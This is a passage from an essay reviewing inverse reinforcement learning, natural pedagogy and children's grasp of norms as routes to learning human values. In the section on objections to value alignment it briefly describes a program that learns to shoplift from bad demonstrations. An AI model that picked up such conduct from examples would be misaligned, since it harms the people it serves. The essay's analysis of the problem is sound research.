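In *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, Heyes (2016) accepts that infants respond to many of these signals but doubts that the responses evolved for teaching. Newly hatched bobwhite quail are more likely to approach a mother's call if they have heard it in answer to their own distress calls. Black iguanas and mouse lemurs respond differently to direct and averted gaze. Heyes argues that infants inherit general tendencies for bonding and social learning, and that experience with other people adapts these tendencies to teaching.

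Attention may also explain some of the evidence. *Is ostension any more than attention?* (Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues, 2014) found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object after eye contact, but also after the adult had looked down and shivered. However, *Learning Process of Gaze Following* describes an experiment in which infants followed gaze after eye contact or infant-directed speech but not after an eye-catching animation, and a later study in Vanuatu found the same. The review *Do the Eyes Have It?* found few studies that compared eye gaze directly with other ways of getting attention, and their results were inconsistent.

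The dispute is about where the sensitivity comes from and how specific it is. On either account, children can come to recognise that a demonstration is for their benefit, which Abbeel and Ng's program cannot do.

Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023) report in *The cultural evolution of teaching* that children in many small-scale societies learn largely by watching and joining in, much as Lave's tailors did. Among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, children under four hear less than a minute of speech directed to them per hour of daylight. When hunter-gatherers and people in similar societies give abstract explanations, they are usually about complex skills, such as spear hunting, or things that are hard to learn by watching, such as social norms.

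### Machines that expect a teacher

Some researchers have tried to design machine learners to treat the expert's behavior as teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) makes the optimistic case that a human who teaches and a robot that interprets the human as a teacher can together reach stronger conclusions more quickly.

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why the choice of demonstrations matters even when every demonstration is perfect. In their example, one square in a grid of six is grey. A route that has no reason to cross the grey square shows that grey is no better than white, but the two could be equally good. A route that starts in the top right corner detours around the grey square, which shows that grey is worse. Brown and Niekum built a learner that assumes demonstrations are chosen to be informative, and it learned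 more efficiently from such demonstrations than a standard method did.

In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) have a teacher repeatedly choose one example from a small batch. A naive learner uses only the chosen example, while their teacher-aware learner also considers why a helpful teacher would have preferred that example to the rest of the batch. They prove that the teacher-aware learner learns faster, and report that it also has an advantage with human teachers.

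Cooperative games have also become much larger. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier ones had about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, and goals such as collecting lemons. The paper's Minecraft-like world has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The larger games are more realistic, but a robot still has to assume something about how the human chooses actions.

### The risk of wrongly assuming a teacher

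Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when that assumption is wrong. In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. A person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either if grass is allowed, and always takes the pavement if it is not. A teacher would always walk on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it is.

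Suppose the robot initially gives both possibilities a probability of 50%, and then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes that the person is just going somewhere, the probability that grass is allowed becomes

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

If the robot assumes that the person is teaching, its probability that grass is allowed falls to 0, even though the person may just have happened to take the pavement. The opposite mistake, failing to recognise a teacher, is milder. It leaves the probability at one third when the robot could have been certain that grass is forbidden.

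Milli and Dragan prove that this holds for any game in which human and robot share the same payoff. Writing the human's behaviour first and the robot's assumption second, the payoffs rank as follows:

(teaching, teaching) ≥ (teaching, doing) ≥ (doing, doing) ≥ (doing, teaching)

The proof has three steps. By definition, a robot that assumes the human is teaching is the best partner for a teacher. Also by definition, teaching helps a robot that assumes the human is just doing the task at least as much as doing the task does. This second robot is also the best partner for someone who is just doing the task. Therefore, a robot that mistakes someone doing the task for a teacher can never do better than one that makes the opposite mistake.

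They then tested both kinds of robot on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. The robot that assumed teaching did worst with people who were just doing the task, as the proof predicts. Surprisingly, it did no better than the other robot even with people whom Ho and colleagues had asked to teach. It was slightly less accurate with them, but that difference could be chance.

Part of the reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of a doer. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the whole result, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

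A model that predicts people's actions better wouldn't necessarily help, because it might predict the frequency of unmistakable actions more accurately while interpreting ambiguous ones worse.

Yuan and colleagues' success with human teachers suggests that a learner that assumes the expert is trying to teach can still do well in some settings. Their teachers only had to choose from a batch of ready-made examples, which is probably easier than composing a demonstration.

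Teaching as well as possible is much harder for an expert than performing well. The expert has to know what the learner believes and how it draws conclusions, then compare all the possible demonstrations. Milli and Dragan call it unrealistic to expect people always to find the best one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise concede that nobody could program both the human and the robot with an agreed set of policies. Tacit skills may be even harder to teach, since a master who cannot state a rule may not realise that it needs showing. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots might be better if people find them easier to teach.

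### Records that nobody made for a machine

The problem takes a different form with logs and archives, because the people who produced them were not teaching a machine and often were not teaching anyone. None of these experiments used logs or archives, so applying their results to learning values from such records requires inference.

When a record shows people simply doing their work, it is safer not to treat its omissions as deliberate lessons. Suppose a doctor's notes never mention comforting a patient's family. A program that treated the notes as a lesson in good medicine would infer that comforting families was unimportant, but the doctor may have done it every day and had no reason to write it down.

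Even a program that makes the right assumption may learn less from an expert at work than from a teacher. Like the expert who went straight to the best area of the map, people at work mostly reveal the option they prefer, and little about how they would rank the others. They also have no reason to point out what they take for granted, whereas the teaching cook drew attention to the hand-washing. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) add in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that records include redundant information and unnecessary motions that a learner should not imitate.

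Archives also contain plenty of teaching, in cookery books, sermons and manuals, but it is meant for people. Milli and Dragan's proof is less reassuring here, because it assumes that the teacher's choices help the particular robot that is learning. A first-aid manual covers choking far more than normal eating, because its readers already know how to eat. A program that treated the manual as a representative sample of meals would badly overestimate how often people choke.

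A learner that interacts with an expert can get more informative demonstrations even if the expert isn't trying to teach. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a maze in which a human heads for a target that the learner does not know, and the learner decides which doors to unlock. Each new layout makes the human choose a route again, and the choice can reveal something that earlier routes did not. A program learning from an archive cannot prompt new choices, because it only has records of choices people have already made.

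## Can an expert's values be read from the expert's behaviour?

A program cannot work out what an expert wants from the expert's behaviour, even if it has a complete record of that behaviour, knows exactly how the environment works, and can rely on the expert never to make a mistake. Ng and Russell pointed this out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They called the difficulty *degeneracy*, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

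The extreme case is the function that scores every situation zero. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, every policy is optimal under this function, so it is always a possible answer. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, among the functions that fit, one that separates the expert's policy from other policies as far as possible. This excludes the zero function, but it is only a way to break ties, and the function chosen may not be the expert's real reward function.

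### A driver who avoids the school

An invented example with three states shows why the choice matters. A delivery driver starts each morning at a depot and can take the bypass, take the road past a school, or stay at the depot. The driver takes the bypass every day. Here are two reward functions that would explain this:

| | Depot | Bypass | School road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 0 | 10 | 8 |
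| Second reward function | 0 | 10 | −50 |

Under the first reward function, the school road is nearly as good as the bypass. Under the second, the driver would rather not work at all than drive past the school. The best policy under both is to take the bypass, so no amount of recorded driving would show which is right while the bypass is open. If the council closes it, a driver with the first reward function takes the school road, while a driver with the second stays at the depot.

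While the bypass is open, the difference doesn't matter for a program that only has to do the driver's job. The program can take the bypass as often as the driver does, just as Abbeel and Ng's program matched its expert's totals without the true weights. Once the bypass closes, the program has no behaviour to match. It has to predict how the driver would rank the two remaining options, and the driver has never had to choose between them.

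Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two uses of the technique. The inferred reward has to be right if the aim is to find out what a person wants, but if the aim is imitation, it can differ from the demonstrator's real reward as long as it helps the program to imitate. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different way of choosing questions for each purpose.

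Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every number in a row of the table would not change the driver's choice on any road network. The ambiguity about the school road is more serious, but a program could resolve it by watching the driver on a day when the bypass was closed, as long as the driver still made no mistakes.

### Values and mistakes together

Real drivers forget things, misjudge distances and act from habit. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's goals into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness, and behaviour is the joint result:

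planner(reward) = policy

A program observes only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward. For the driver who always takes the bypass, the possible explanations include these:

- The driver plans well and likes the bypass best.
- The driver plans as badly as possible, always picking the worst option, and hates the bypass.
- The driver has a fixed habit of taking the bypass and wants nothing.
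- The driver looks only one step ahead and gets a reward for doing whatever the driver in fact does.

Closing the bypass no longer helps reveal the driver's preferences, because if the driver then stays at the depot, a program can conclude either that the driver prefers waiting to the school road, or that the driver hates waiting even more than the school road and has again picked the worst option.

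Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. They also use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to argue that a machine trying to serve the person has no safe policy. Whatever policy it follows, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

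Scientists face a similar problem because infinitely many theories fit any data. They usually prefer the simplest, a preference known as Occam's razor. The paper's main claim is that Occam's razor does not help to infer values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has three steps.

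The first step shows that the silly explanations are among the simplest. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the policy by running one on the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. Anyone who has the policy can get the habit explanation by adding "do this whatever the goal". With c for the length of a short instruction,

K(policy) ≤ K(planner, reward) + c

K(habit, zero reward) ≤ K(policy) + c

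The habit explanation is therefore at most 2c longer than the simplest explanation of any kind.

The second step is that putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. A program therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether the driver loves or hates the bypass.

The third step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is considerably more complex than the silly ones. They point out that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can change how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. Cultures and individuals also differ on what counts as irrational, and people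 have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate goals from errors.

The first two steps are hard to fault, although they depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could give the sensible explanation a one-character name, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But the steps need operations such as changing a sign or picking the largest number from a list, which ordinary languages do in a line or two.

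The third step is weaker. Disagreement about what is rational might mean that there are several sensible explanations, each fairly simple. But the conclusion mostly holds without this step. If the sensible explanation were as simple as the silly ones, they would rank about equally on simplicity, and the program would still have no reason to choose the right one. The conjecture only determines whether a preference for simplicity would favour a wrong explanation or just fail to favour the right one.

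One objection is that the silly explanations may contain more than they seem to. If the shortest description of the driver is "pursues these goals with these biases", then the habit explanation contains the same goals and biases, labelled as habit. A programmer who looked inside might recognise them, but would still have to judge which part to call a goal, because the driver's behaviour does not determine that.

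Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They are fairly optimistic that a few such assumptions, combined with plenty of data, would be enough. Even the weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance rules out the possibility that the driver always picks the worst option.

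### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Researchers usually assume more than that. A common model is *Boltzmann rationality*, which treats people as rational but noisy:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

A higher β means a more careful person. With β at 0.5, a driver with the first reward function would take the bypass on about 73% of mornings and the school road on 27%. A driver with the second would take the bypass on 99% of mornings and almost never pass the school. The program can now tell the two drivers apart without waiting for the bypass to close, because it can infer from their mistakes how they rank the other options. An expert who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one if the program knows what kind of mistakes to expect.

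Human mistakes are not random, however. A driver may dislike passing the school but still do so on a third of mornings, out of habit from before the bypass opened. A program that assumes mistakes are random will conclude that this driver likes the school road nearly as much as the bypass.

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors of this kind the standard models can tolerate. A program that assumes a perfect expert has no guarantee of inferring the right reward function if that assumption is wrong in any way. The noisy model still leads to a reward function with the right best policies, provided that the real person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best actions most often. The driver with the old habit meets this condition, and the program correctly infers that the bypass is best. But the noisy model guarantees the right ranking of all policies, including the inferior ones,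 only if it is wrong about nothing except β. When the bypass closes, the program needs that ranking to choose among the remaining routes, and because its ranking is wrong, it will send its van past the school.

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models guarantees an exactly correct reward if the discount factor or the account of how the environment responds to actions is wrong. Two years later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee even a roughly correct reward, contrary to their earlier expectation. The paper measures error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Any difference between the assumed discount factor and the real one can produce an error of about 0.5,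 which is roughly what a random guess would give, because almost all pairs of reward functions are about that far apart.

A small difference in the discount factor can matter this much because rewards at different steps may cancel at one factor but not at another. Suppose a reward function gives the driver a bonus of 9,000 points for entering the bypass and a penalty of 10,000 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later penalty is worth exactly 9,000 points, so the two cancel and don't affect behaviour. A program that assumes 0.9 therefore cannot detect them from the driver's behaviour. If the real factor is 0.901, the penalty is worth 9,010 points, and the net loss of 10 cancels the bypass's entire value. If the bonus and penalty were scaled up, an even smaller difference in the discount factor would matter. Researchers call additions of this kind *potential shaping*.

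Small errors in the record of behaviour can do similar damage. Two people might be almost indifferent between two roads but lean in opposite directions, by 0.01 points. With β at 1, one would take the left road 50.25% of the time and the other 49.75%. Slightly inaccurate counts could lead a program to confuse the two people, even though they are opposites on Skalse and Abate's scale. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward can rule out large errors of this sort.

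These are worst-case results. A single pair of reward functions that a program could confuse is enough to break a guarantee, even if most pairs cause no trouble. It seems unlikely that real drivers have preferences resembling a 10,000-point loan. The scale also doesn't measure how much is at stake, so a mix-up between two nearly indifferent people counts as a complete failure. Skalse and Abate say that some of the problems may disappear if researchers restrict the reward functions they consider. However, it is hard to ensure that the restricted set still contains the true one. For now, they recommend examining inferred rewards carefully and combining them with other sources of information.

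### More evidence, and sets of answers

One such source is a second expert. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considered one expert in one environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on a proof that two or more experts with different discount factors, or in different environments, can under certain conditions reveal the reward function up to a constant. It gives a condition on the rank of a matrix that holds exactly when the experts can do so. Different discount factors help because the imaginary loan that makes no difference to one driver will leave a driver with another discount factor worse off, so the second driver's behaviour can expose it.

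This method works only if the experts want the same thing and the program has information about how they differ in other ways. It would not apply to a depot where only some drivers worry about the school. It also does not resolve the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann, because it still assumes that the experts choose well.

Another option is to ask the driver to compare the school road with staying at the depot. Comparisons can cover options that a competent person never takes, which demonstrations leave out. But answering is also behaviour, and inferring values from it requires assuming that people answer honestly and know what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

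A third approach is to keep every reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal, instead of looking for a single one. Researchers have studied this set, called the *feasible reward set*, since 2021. It includes both rows of the driver's table. When the bypass closed, a machine that used both would account for the possibility that driving past the school is a serious mistake.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that a program cannot learn this set efficiently when the number of situations is very large, as it is in real driving, unless it can make further assumptions. They propose instead to grade each reward function by how far the expert falls short of the best possible score under it. If a function gave the bypass 10 points and the school road 12, the driver would be 2 points short, so that function would be slightly incompatible with the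 driver's behaviour. The program can grade any function it is given without describing the whole set. The zero function still gets a perfect grade, because the expert cannot fall short when every score is zero.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect experts to narrow the set of possible reward functions. Somebody first states how far, at most, each expert could fall short of the best score. The program then keeps only the reward functions consistent with all of these limits.

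Suppose a second driver always takes the school road, and a supervisor says this driver is never more than 3 points short of the best. Under the first reward function in the table, the second driver is 2 points short, which is allowed. Under the second function, the driver is 60 points short, so the program can rule that function out, which it could not do from the better driver's record alone. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough variety among the demonstrators, a program can recover the reward functions that fit an ideal expert even if none of the demonstrators came close to ideal. They also construct cases in which the error of maximum-entropy and ranking methods never goes away.

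All of this depends on the supervisor being right. If the second driver is reckless and the school road is worth −50, the program has discarded the correct explanation. The stated limits are assumptions about how rational people are, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that they must come from something other than the behaviour. The same is true of the rough guess at the reward function that Junca and Leiva ask the designer to supply.

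### An attempt to learn value systems

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) tried to infer explicit values, such as sustainability, rather than a single reward. Their program first learns what each value means in practice, for example how well each stretch of road serves sustainability. It then learns how much weight a particular individual gives to each value.

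They illustrate the weights with two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates them as follows:

city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

This traveller takes the motorway, even though efficiency has the larger weight and the motorway is the less efficient route. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the weights also depend on the units of measurement, so a weight twice as large doesn't necessarily mean somebody cares twice as much.

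The first stage used comparisons between pairs of trajectories, each with a number showing how much better one trajectory served a given value. It used comparisons because demonstrations give no information about the ranking of options that nobody takes. The second stage used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

They tested the method on two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balanced "professionalism", which meant following good practice, against "proximity", which meant saving lives at all costs. The simulation had 1,200 possible situations, and the program learned from 10,000 comparisons for each value. It recovered the weights the firefighters gave the two values to within 0.002 and correctly predicted more than 99% of their preferences between randomly chosen trajectories.

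The second simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced every driver's choice of routes exactly, apart from ties, but it did not always recover the drivers' values. One simulated driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The program inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, giving some weight to sustainability when the driver gave it none.

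Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the fact that driving on faster roads also tended to use less fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver worried about fuel would often choose the same route. The program still predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between random pairs of routes, and at least 97% for all the other drivers. The inferred weights would be good enough for many purposes in that city. But if electric cars weakened the link between speed and fuel, the real and inferred weights could lead to different routes, much as the two reward functions did when the bypass closed.

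The simulated drivers and firefighters also chose as the program assumed they would. They had no habits or biases to mistake for values, and the numbers in the comparisons came from their real scores. The results show the method can work when its assumptions hold. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they still need to test it on real sequences of human decisions.

### How people read one another

People face the same ambiguity when they infer each other's preferences. In *People Learn Other People's Preferences Through Inverse Decision-Making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) had participants rank 47 choices made by other people by how strongly each one suggested a preference for a particular item. The rankings agreed well with a model that works backwards from a choice to the preferences likely to have produced it, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. For example, giving up three chocolate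 bars to get one orange is far better evidence that someone likes oranges than taking a hamper that happens to contain an orange.

The experiment tested whether people reason like the model, not whether they are right about others. It suggests that people, too, start from an assumption about how choices follow from preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar view. People often agree about what somebody wants and when that person is being irrational. Since behaviour alone cannot settle these questions, they argue, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation.

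People agree only up to a point about why others act as they do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. A machine could learn from people's judgements about one another, but its designers would first have to decide that those judgements were worth trusting, and perhaps choose whose judgements to use.

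An apprentice at the depot would have much more information than the recordings provide. If the experienced driver yawns and misses a turning, the apprentice knows what tiredness is like and doesn't conclude that the driver wanted to take the longer route. The apprentice also knows before starting work that people worry about children near traffic.

The apprentice can also ask why the vans never use the school road, and the driver's explanation can cover cases that neither of them has yet met. The driver might say that children run out between the parked cars, that the speed bumps damage the parcels, or that the drivers at this depot expect it of one another. All three answers fit the record of vans taking the bypass in the morning, but they have different implications for a Sunday, when the school is empty.

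Questions and explanations don't always reveal an expert's values either. Apprentice midwives in Yucatán rarely asked questions, and the masters Polanyi described could not state some of the rules they followed. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. But apprentices who stay for years will probably see the usual routine break down now and then. When the masters in Tailors' Alley discussed the order for burial clothes, for example, the apprentices could presumably hear some of their reasons.

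## What do membership and shared norms add to a learned reward function?

Suppose a master tailor makes twenty pairs of trousers in the weeks before a holiday. The master normally oversews the raw edges inside, because bare edges fray after a few washes. On the busiest day, the master makes two pairs and leaves their edges bare. Those two pairs look the same as the others from the outside, and the customers pay the usual price.

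A program that learned the master's preferences from this record could explain the two unfinished pairs in at least two ways. If its features included how busy the shop was, it could infer that the master prefers bare edges when time is short. Otherwise, it could treat the two pairs as random mistakes. The master finished the edges on nine pairs for every one left bare, so a Boltzmann model with β at 1 would assign finishing them a reward about 2.2 points (ln 9) higher than leaving them bare. A program that matched the master's totals, as Abbeel and Ng's does, would leave about one pair in ten unfinished.

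An apprentice in the shop might conclude that the master cut a corner. This is a judgement about what tailors ought to do, and it is compatible with any account of what the master preferred. The master may have deliberately put the waiting customers ahead of the finish, and may be ready to do the same next year. The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, but it treats a mistake as a failure to do what one prefers. Cutting a corner is a lapse, which is a failure to meet a *norm*, a shared standard that people may hold each other to. People can lapse while doing exactly what they prefer.

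More data about what the master prefers would not establish whether the master's work is good. If the master left the trouser edges bare for ten years, the program would assign a higher probability to the master preferring them that way. An apprentice who had seen trousers from other shops would instead grow more certain that the master did poor work.

### MacIntyre on entering a practice

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explained in *After Virtue* (1981) why a standard can bind the master as well as the apprentice. He defined a *practice* as a complex, cooperative activity that has its own standards of excellence and offers goods that people can get only by taking part. Chess and farming are practices, but planting turnips is too simple to be one.

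In MacIntyre's example, an adult who wants to teach chess to an uninterested child offers sweets for playing and more for winning. A child who wants only the sweets has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. In time the child may come to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analysis and imagination, and cheating then defeats the child's own purpose. Sweets are an *external* good, which people can also get in other ways, while the pleasures of playing well are *internal* to chess. The money from the holiday orders is also an external good, and the master earns it just as surely with bare edges.

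According to MacIntyre, entering a practice means accepting the authority of its standards and that one's own performance falls short of them. Newcomers have to adjust their tastes to the standards. Someone who starts out judging good tailoring by their own preferences will not learn much about it. Practitioners can change the standards over time but, as in Polanyi's account, they have to learn them first.

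The master also entered the trade on these terms, so the apprentice can judge the master's work by the standards the master taught. The 2004 algorithm cannot judge the demonstration this way, because the demonstration is its only standard.

On MacIntyre's account, the standard is not simply whatever practitioners do, so a newcomer needs some other way to find out what it is. Much of the evidence is still behaviour, such as what tailors say about one another's work and which garments they would refuse to put their name to, but a demonstration of sewing contains none of this. MacIntyre also allowed that some practices might be evil, so showing that a practice requires an action does not show that the action is right.

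### Children who correct a puppet

People begin very early to treat behaviour as right or wrong, not just as usual or unusual. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) measured 11-month-olds' pupils, because pupils widen in surprise. The infants showed surprise when a group rejected somebody who behaved like everyone else, or welcomed somebody who behaved differently.

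By the age of three, children enforce rules themselves. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds with invented games. In one, an adult pushed a block across a board with a bat until it fell into a gutter, and called this "daxing". The adult also tilted the board so that the block slid into the gutter, but treated this as an accidental mistake. A puppet then said he was going to dax, and tilted the board.

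Three-year-olds often objected, sometimes in words that referred to a rule, such as "It does not go like this!" Children rarely objected to the same tilt in a control condition, where the adult had shown both actions as equally good options and Max said only that he would show the child something. Two-year-olds also protested more when the tilt was a mistake, but mostly with commands such as "Take the stick!"

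This resembles the case of the master tailor. The children saw one adult perform two actions, and they took one as the rule and the other as a mistake because of how the adult presented them. A recording of the actions alone would contain one push and one tilt, with no sign of which was correct.

In a second experiment, with another 24 three-year-olds, even the lesson was the same in both conditions. The children learned a game in which a red and blue block served as a die, and players could post a block through a hole in a wall only when the die showed blue. Max said either that he would play the game too or that he would rather build, and in both conditions he then built something with the blocks. Children protested far more when he had said he would play. Partial eta squared, an effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for all protests and 0.49 for those that used the language of rules.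 A simpler version with 24 two-year-olds gave 0.23. The children's like or dislike of building with blocks was the same in both conditions, so a preference cannot explain the difference.

Rakoczy and colleagues had named the games and taught them to the children. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) found that three-year-olds also infer rules without any teaching or rule-like language, if the adult performs the action as something familiar rather than improvised. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016) found that three-year-olds, whom it calls "promiscuous normativists", inferred a rule even when the adult had given no sign that there was one, and then enforced it on others.

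Children also distinguish a rule from another person's preference. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. Each child picked the items they liked best, then heard somebody recommend different ones. The children gave up their own choice more often when the speaker presented the recommendation as the way things are done than as a personal preference. This happened even when the speaker was another child, so deference to adults does not explain it.

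Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) found that three-year-olds enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group, but objected to harm by anyone. In *Young children think you can opt out of social-conventional but not moral practices*, Josephs and Rakoczy (2016) add that children let people opt out of a convention, but not a moral rule, by declining to take part. A tailor who openly sold trousers with bare edges at a lower price would have opted out of a convention about finishing. The master in the example let customers pay for a finish they did not get, which is harder to excuse.

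The experiments suggest that an apprentice could mistake the shortcut for a rule instead of recognising it as a lapse. If a newcomer inferred rules as quickly as these three-year-olds and first visited the shop on the busiest day, they might conclude that trousers ought to have bare edges and correct anyone who oversewed them. An apprentice avoids this error by seeing the other eighteen pairs, hearing the master apologise for the rush, or working beside other tailors.

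Learners may also put more trust in practitioners who follow shared norms. Oláh and Király (2019), in *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, showed 45 three-year-olds videos of two people, one who used tools in the usual way and one who did not. Both then demonstrated how to build a tower, using methods that differed in one respect. Children were more willing to copy the conventional person, whether or not the two had signalled that they were teaching. By analogy, an apprentice who catches a master cutting corners might trust the master less on other matters.

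Psychologists disagree about how much the protests prove. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question what the puppet method can reveal about a child's understanding of norms, since a child who protests might just want to see the familiar action again. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) reply that many of the studies controlled for familiarity and varied whether the unusual action broke a rule. The experiment with the die is one example. Heyes (2023) argues that people's actions create the mental processes for understanding rules anew in each generation. If that is right, the ability to understand rules depends less on a special inheritance than its early appearance suggests, and a machine might be able to learn it too.

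### Three objections to inferring values as rewards

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that a reward function inferred from behaviour is an inadequate basis for ethical machines. They were responding to a suggestion by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others that inverse reinforcement learning could achieve *value alignment*, in which AI systems act as people want them to.

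Arnold and colleagues point out that a program can learn bad behavior from bad examples. In an invented shop, an agent can buy a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to it, or steal it. An agent caught stealing loses 100 points. Ignoring a small charge for time spent in the shop, the agent gains 30 by buying and an average of 60 − 100p by stealing, where p is the chance of getting caught. Stealing is better whenever p is below 0.3, and a program that learned from such agents would learn to shoplift. Arnold and colleagues admit that anyone who learns morality by observation faces this problem, but they object that an inferred reward function is hard to correct afterwards, for instance by talking to the program.

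Their more distinctive objections concern accountability, counterfactuals and history. People who share a space with a machine expect it to account for what it does. A robot asked why it is standing in a queue could say that this is what it has learned queuing looks like, that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how a queue works. Only the last answer refers to a norm. Behaviour alone can also mislead observers about which norm somebody is following. One person might respond to a patient in pain by calling a nurse and another by holding the patient's hand, though both are attending to someone who is suffering.

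*Counterfactuals* are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. Arnold and colleagues argue that people rely on them when they blame or excuse. If the apprentice asks what the master would have done with one more day, a tailor who answers "I would have finished the edges" is very different from one who answers "the same", even if they made identical trousers.

A program with a reward function and a model of its environment can work out what it would have done with an extra day by planning again with the day added. If the reward is a short list of named features and weights, a person can also read it. But a customer whose trousers have frayed wants to know whether the tailor regards bare edges as acceptable, and can't learn that from a prediction of the program's conduct or a weight of −2.2.

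The objection about history can be proved with an example. Suppose the shop charges for alterations but repairs its own faulty seams for free. Both jobs end with mended trousers on the counter, and the trousers look the same. If the program's description of the situation is just "mended trousers on the counter", it omits why they were mended, which determines whether the shop should charge.

Arnold and colleagues construct an abstract case of this kind with three situations, in one of which the right action alternates between two options. They rely on a standard theorem that, for any reward function over situations and actions, some policy that always takes the same action in the same situation earns the highest possible reward. In the shop, that policy would charge everybody or nobody, so it would be wrong half the time if paid jobs and free repairs alternate. A reward function could assign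 the same reward to charging and not charging. The correct behaviour would then be among the best policies, but so would charging for every repair that should be free.

### Putting the history into the reward

One reply is to give the program a better description of the trousers. If the tailor pins a ticket to every pair returned with a faulty seam, mended trousers with a ticket and mended trousers without one become two situations, and an ordinary reward function can give the right answer in each.

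Arnold and colleagues anticipate this. To allow for every conceivable norm, the description of each situation would have to include the agent's entire history. The agent would then never be in the same situation twice and could not generalise from one case to another. Recording only the history that matters avoids this, but something other than inverse reinforcement learning would have to decide what matters. Even then, recording just ten yes-or-no facts about the past would turn each situation into 1,024.

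The reply is right about what reward functions can express. Planning methods for explicit rules use the same trick. They convert a rule into a small automaton that tracks how far the agent has complied, and add the automaton's state to the description of the situation. For the free repairs, the automaton has to store one fact, the one recorded on the ticket. A program that starts from recordings has to discover which facts to store, because it has no rule that specifies them. Language models have made this easier because they can use the whole conversation so far without anyone choosing which facts to store, although they still have to learn which ones matter.

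If a norm can be stated precisely, there is probably a reward function that produces the required conduct in every situation the designer has described. A rich enough reward function can also cover what ought to happen after a breach, such as calling a customer back and repairing their trousers for free.

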